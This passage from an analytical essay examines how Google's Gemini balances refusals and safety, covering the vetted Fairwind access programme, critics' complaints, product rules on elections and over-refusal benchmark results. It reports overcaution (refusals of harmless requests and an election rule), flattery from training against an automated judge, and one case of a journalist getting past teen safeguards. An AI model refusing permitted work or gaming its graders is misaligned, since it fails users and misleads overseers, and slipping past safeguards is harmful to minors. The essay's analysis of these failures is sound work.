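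Helping the wrong person also becomes more dangerous as the models improve. In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three months later, it called the information from 3.1 Pro "highly accurate and actionable", but not complete or novel enough at critical stages to give an attacker major help. By August 2026, some of the experts who tested 3.7 Flash could get accurate, actionable information covering every stage of both scenarios they tried. The model reached an alert threshold, Google's early warning that a model is approaching a critical capability level. At that level, a model could add substantially to the risk of severe harm. Google concluded that 3.7 Flash was still below it, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to some of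 the details. If each violation can do more damage, keeping the violation rate constant is no longer enough, at least in these fields.

For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google strengthened the safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks and also trained the model "to minimize refusals for beneficial uses". Unjustified refusals rose by only 0.25 points and text violations fell by 1.35, which is consistent with the two efforts balancing each other. However, these are general tests, and Google does not report separately how often the model refuses legitimate work in biology or security.

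For cybersecurity, Google has also begun to check who the user is. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. The programme gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms early access to Google's strongest tools for finding and repairing security flaws. Its first model was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised version of 3.8 Flash. Google counted more than 650 partners at launch. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, argued that early access lets defenders strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit the same capabilities.

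Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions. Google runs background checks on each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may use the models for tasks that could serve either attack or defence, such as analysing malware or simulating an authorised attack, but only for defensive purposes or academic research. They must limit access to their own security teams, make each user log in individually, and track what employees do. They may not share or resell access.

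Such checks give Google information that isn't in the prompt. Suppose that one in five members of the public who send a certain request mean harm, compared with one in 1,000 users at vetted organisations. If the model's threshold for refusing is a 10% chance of harmful intent, it should refuse the public and answer the vetted users, although both groups typed the same words. Trusting vetted users is different from believing a stranger who claims to be a security engineer, because Google has checked their organisation and can withdraw its access.

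Google used the programme for its next major release four weeks later. On 30 September it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). The first users were a select group of defenders in the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). They received the model without its cyber guardrails (Kovacs, 2026; Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google said the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*, so defenders had a head start of about two weeks with the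 model itself.

Vetting also has weaknesses. An approved organisation can employ a dishonest engineer or have a password stolen, and Google requires phishing-resistant logins to reduce the risk of theft. A security researcher who works alone, or a small clinic without a security team, may have the same need as a Fairwind partner but no practical way to qualify. Any Google Cloud customer can run Google's code-repair tool with the publicly available models, but a model that cannot verify its user still has to judge the request by its wording. Background checks are practical for several hundred organisations, but hardly for every individual user, such as a parent asking about bleach.

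## The case that Gemini still refuses too much

Other critics think Google has loosened Gemini too little. In *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz called Gemini "far too restrictive" and saw little danger in models of that generation. He learned almost nothing new from Google's desiderata, since any developer wants its model to help when no other rule conflicts. He thought they compared poorly with the Model Spec, OpenAI's much longer account of how its models should behave.

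His own use of Gemini had made him sceptical. He read the targets as a promise to explain refusals, and called that part "a total failure in my experience". He wrote that Gemini gave no explanation when it refused, especially when it had no good reason to, and that the few explanations he had seen were far from objective in tone. These are one writer's impressions of models that Google has since replaced several times, so they are weak evidence about Gemini today.

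A year later, Mowshowitz reviewed the report on Gemini 2.5. He accepted that Google's scores were improving but thought the models still refused far too many harmless requests and answered far too many harmful ones. He was dismayed that Google was extending automated red teaming to tone, helpfulness and neutrality, because he expected this to give the model a very poor personality. He had a similar worry about the Critic, the model that grades responses during training, and cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. A model trained against an automated judge of respectfulness may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, such as flattery. Several users he quoted complained that 2.5 Pro opened its replies with compliments, though there is no evidence that the tone tests were the cause.

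### Refusals that the policies require

Google's helpfulness targets cannot remove a refusal that its safety policies require. If Google forbids more content, a model that follows both perfectly will refuse more often, and Google will not count those refusals as unjustified in its tests. Part of the dispute over whether Gemini refuses too much is therefore about what the policies forbid.

A romance novelist might ask Gemini for an explicit love scene. Google's guidelines for the app rule out "pornography or erotic content". The clause about artistic context might permit some explicit scenes, but Google does not say which. Gemini could skip the sex and resume the next morning, which would suit many novels but not a genre whose readers expect explicit scenes. Mowshowitz wanted looser rules on sexual content in particular. He objected that Google did not distinguish content that nobody should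 get from content that adults could choose to allow, and so held everyone to rules suitable for an eight-year-old.

The rule on medical advice depends on what most experts believe, and they are sometimes wrong. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, before researchers showed that a bacterium was often responsible. A model that followed Google's rule then might have withheld the better advice. The rule leaves some room for dissenting views. When someone asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Google wants Gemini to explain that the claim is false and then give some of the popular arguments. Gemini could describe a disputed treatment the same way and explain why most doctors reject it. A patient who wanted a dosing plan for that treatment would probably still get a refusal.

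The app also serves children and people in crisis, which is one reason to keep the policies broad. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1157* describes a spring 2025 test in which a journalist reportedly registered an account for a fictitious 13-year-old and got Gemini to produce sexual role-play, despite added safeguards for teenagers. A separate adult setting would rely on similar safeguards. Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026) reports that Google added a one-touch link to crisis hotlines a month after the family of a man who died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with Gemini. The link stays on screen for the rest of the conversation, so it can accompany an answer as well as a refusal.

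These risks are a stronger argument for protecting minors and people in distress than for giving every adult the same rules. Google said in July 2024 that it was exploring filters that users could adjust to allow a broader range of responses, and it still says in its statement for app users that it is exploring the idea.

### Training, filters and product rules

Someone who gets no answer from Gemini usually cannot tell why. The model may have learned in training to refuse that kind of request. A product-level filter may have blocked an answer the model would have given. Or Google may have a product rule that excludes a whole subject from an app, even where the safety policies would allow an answer.

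According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, Gemini drafts several responses, a safety check removes any that break the guidelines, and the app ranks the rest and shows the best. Google acknowledges that the system sometimes withholds an answer to a reasonable prompt, and that such errors can look like political bias, for example when Gemini answers a question about one side of an issue but not the same question about the other.

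Researchers can sometimes tell whether the system or the model caused a refusal. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusals, which return an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, in which the model declines in words. GPT-5 avoided harmful output more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly by refusing. Because the prompts were unsafe, the results do not show how often either model refuses harmless requests.

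Developers who build on Gemini can adjust some of its filters. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content as adjustable categories. For each one, a developer can choose to block answers when the estimated risk is low or above, medium or above, or only high. Developers cannot change the filters against child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text. They can also add rules for their own product, such as not answering questions about politics.

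Google can fairly reply that a filter error is not evidence about the model, because the adjustable filters work independently of it. If Gemini still refuses after a developer has relaxed the filters, training is the more likely cause. Users of the Gemini app cannot run that check, and a harmless question goes unanswered whether the cause is the filters or the training.

### The rule on elections

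Google's clearest product rule restricted what the Gemini app could say about elections. Google announced the restriction in December 2023 and applied similar ones to other products in 2024, including the AI summaries in Search. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reports that, under guidelines from July 2024, if someone asked who to vote for in the next US presidential election, Gemini was to avoid answering and refer the person to Google Search. On election day, Fortune (2024) quoted the app's standard reply: "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now."

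None of the safety policies forbids an accurate, balanced answer about a candidate's platform, and under the desiderata alone, Gemini should have given one. The rule also stayed in place after the election. Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) still listed politics among the subjects Gemini would not discuss in March 2025. The article tested questions in five areas and found most of the restrictions reasonable but some excessive.

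Google has since relaxed the rule, although a precise statement of the current one is hard to find. Google has removed the voting example from its statement for app users and now wants Gemini to offer a range of views when someone asks for its opinion. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, promised polling locations, registration deadlines and live results in the Gemini app and did not mention the earlier restriction. So Gemini can now give facts about elections, and should presumably answer a question about who to vote for with several views.

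The old rule had a real purpose, because a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. But a company can guard against such errors without refusing. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic shows banners that direct users to official voting information alongside Claude's normal answers.

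A failure in October 2026 showed how hard it is for people outside Google to find the cause of a refusal. Days before the midterms, AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, would not tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. For *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, Katz (2026) asked both AI Mode and the Gemini app. AI Mode pointed to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while the Gemini app named Joe Biden and gave the vote totals.

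Google blamed the refusal on a "technical gap", according to Bickerton (2026) in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*. The company said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and that the same problem affected the 2022 Senate races. AI Mode was naming Biden again by the evening of 28 October, according to Molloy (2026) in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*. Molloy guessed that the check had failed and AI Mode had defaulted to telling people to look the answer up. That would make the refusal a product fault unrelated to the model's training. But Google did not explain why reporters who connected through Canada or Taiwan got a direct answer, and Molloy concluded that nobody outside the company could tell whether the refusal was a glitch or a decision.

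A product can also stop answering without explicitly refusing. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how AI platforms answer voters' questions, found that what it calls Google AI, apparently the search product, began replacing written answers with lists of links from about 2 February 2026. It seemed to do so more on elections than on other subjects.

### Independent tests of unjustified refusals

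Researchers outside Google also use borderline prompts to test for unjustified refusals. *XSTest* (2023) provided an early set and attributed such refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". *OR-Bench* (2024) automated the writing of such prompts to produce them in large numbers. It defines over-refusal much as Google does, and one of its examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

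*FalseReject* (2025) compares models from several companies on these tests and on a newer one of its own. The table lists five of the models and the percentage of prompts each one refused.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2 | 8.5 | 58.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6 | 23.1 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 3.5 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6 | 4.3 | 31.5 |
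| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 0.7 | 18.3 |

A measured refusal rate depends as much on the prompts as on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of the prompts on one test and 58.1% on another. The ranking of models can also change. Llama 3.3 70B refused more often than Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest but much less often on FalseReject. Google does not publish its test prompts, so readers can learn little from its description of Gemini's unjustified refusals as "low".

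In a larger study, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested whether models that refuse less also give more harmful answers. They collected more than seven million responses from 21 models whose weights are public, and used two of those models as judges. The rate of needless refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (*r* = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, had rates of 40.7% and 11.7%. DeepSeek-R1 7B almost never refused a harmless prompt but gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones.

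The Qwen result supports critics who think Google could reduce refusals further without making Gemini more dangerous. It does not prove them right, because a comparison between different models cannot show what would happen if Google changed the refusal threshold on one model. The two judges agreed closely on needless refusals but much less on harmful answers, so the figures for harmful answers are less certain.

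Neither comparison includes Gemini, so neither can show whether Gemini refuses more than its rivals. The evidence on contested political subjects also leaves Gemini out. Al Hasan and Biswas found that many needless refusals involved persuasion, political disagreement or sensitive social topics. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to help set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. Google trains its models differently, and they may not share this weakness.

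Automated graders can also miss refusals. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and 100 unsafe prompts from another test. It found that its grader counted a response as engaging with a harmful request when the model had only directed the user to support services. A similar grader might count AI Mode's referral to the Federal Election Commission as an answer.

### Complaints from users

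Users have complained about specific refusals throughout 2025 and 2026. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a 2025 post on Google's developer forum, the makers of a support app wrote that critical help was vanishing without warning. A commenter blamed Google for silently redirecting developers from an older preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that was the cause, the app broke because the model changed, not because a filter became stricter. In *Detailed Feedback on Gemini 3 Pro (Filters, Creativity, and Safety Concerns)*, a user who had tried the model for two weeks complained that it kept flagging a video-game character as explicit because of her short dress and low neckline.

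The complaints about August 2026 are more dramatic but poorly sourced. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, attributes a wave of refusals to an app update from around 26 August. Users reported that the app blocked harmless fiction and flagged a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The post also cites an app-tracking site's finding that Gemini's rating in Google's app store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. But it relies mostly on forum posts, and it dates one user's report to both 9 August and 9 September, a day after the blog post was published. The lower rating suggests that something annoyed users, but does not establish that the filters were the cause.

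Complaints are also a biased sample, because people who get a useful answer rarely post about it. If an app handled a billion prompts and wrongly refused one in 10,000, it would still produce 100,000 unjustified refusals, enough to fill a forum with complaints. The number of complaints therefore doesn't show how often an app wrongly refuses.

Refusals were less prominent in the responses to a broader request for feedback, which also came from a self-selected group. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Josh Woodward, who leads the Gemini app, asked users on X what it still did badly. More than 1,400 replies arrived within 12 hours, according to 9to5Google's *Google asks for Gemini app feedback & details top 10 requests*. Woodward's list of the ten most common requests began with more reliable links to Google's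 office software. Only the tenth concerned refusals. Users wanted looser limits on images of celebrities, but Google said it would keep those limits for now.
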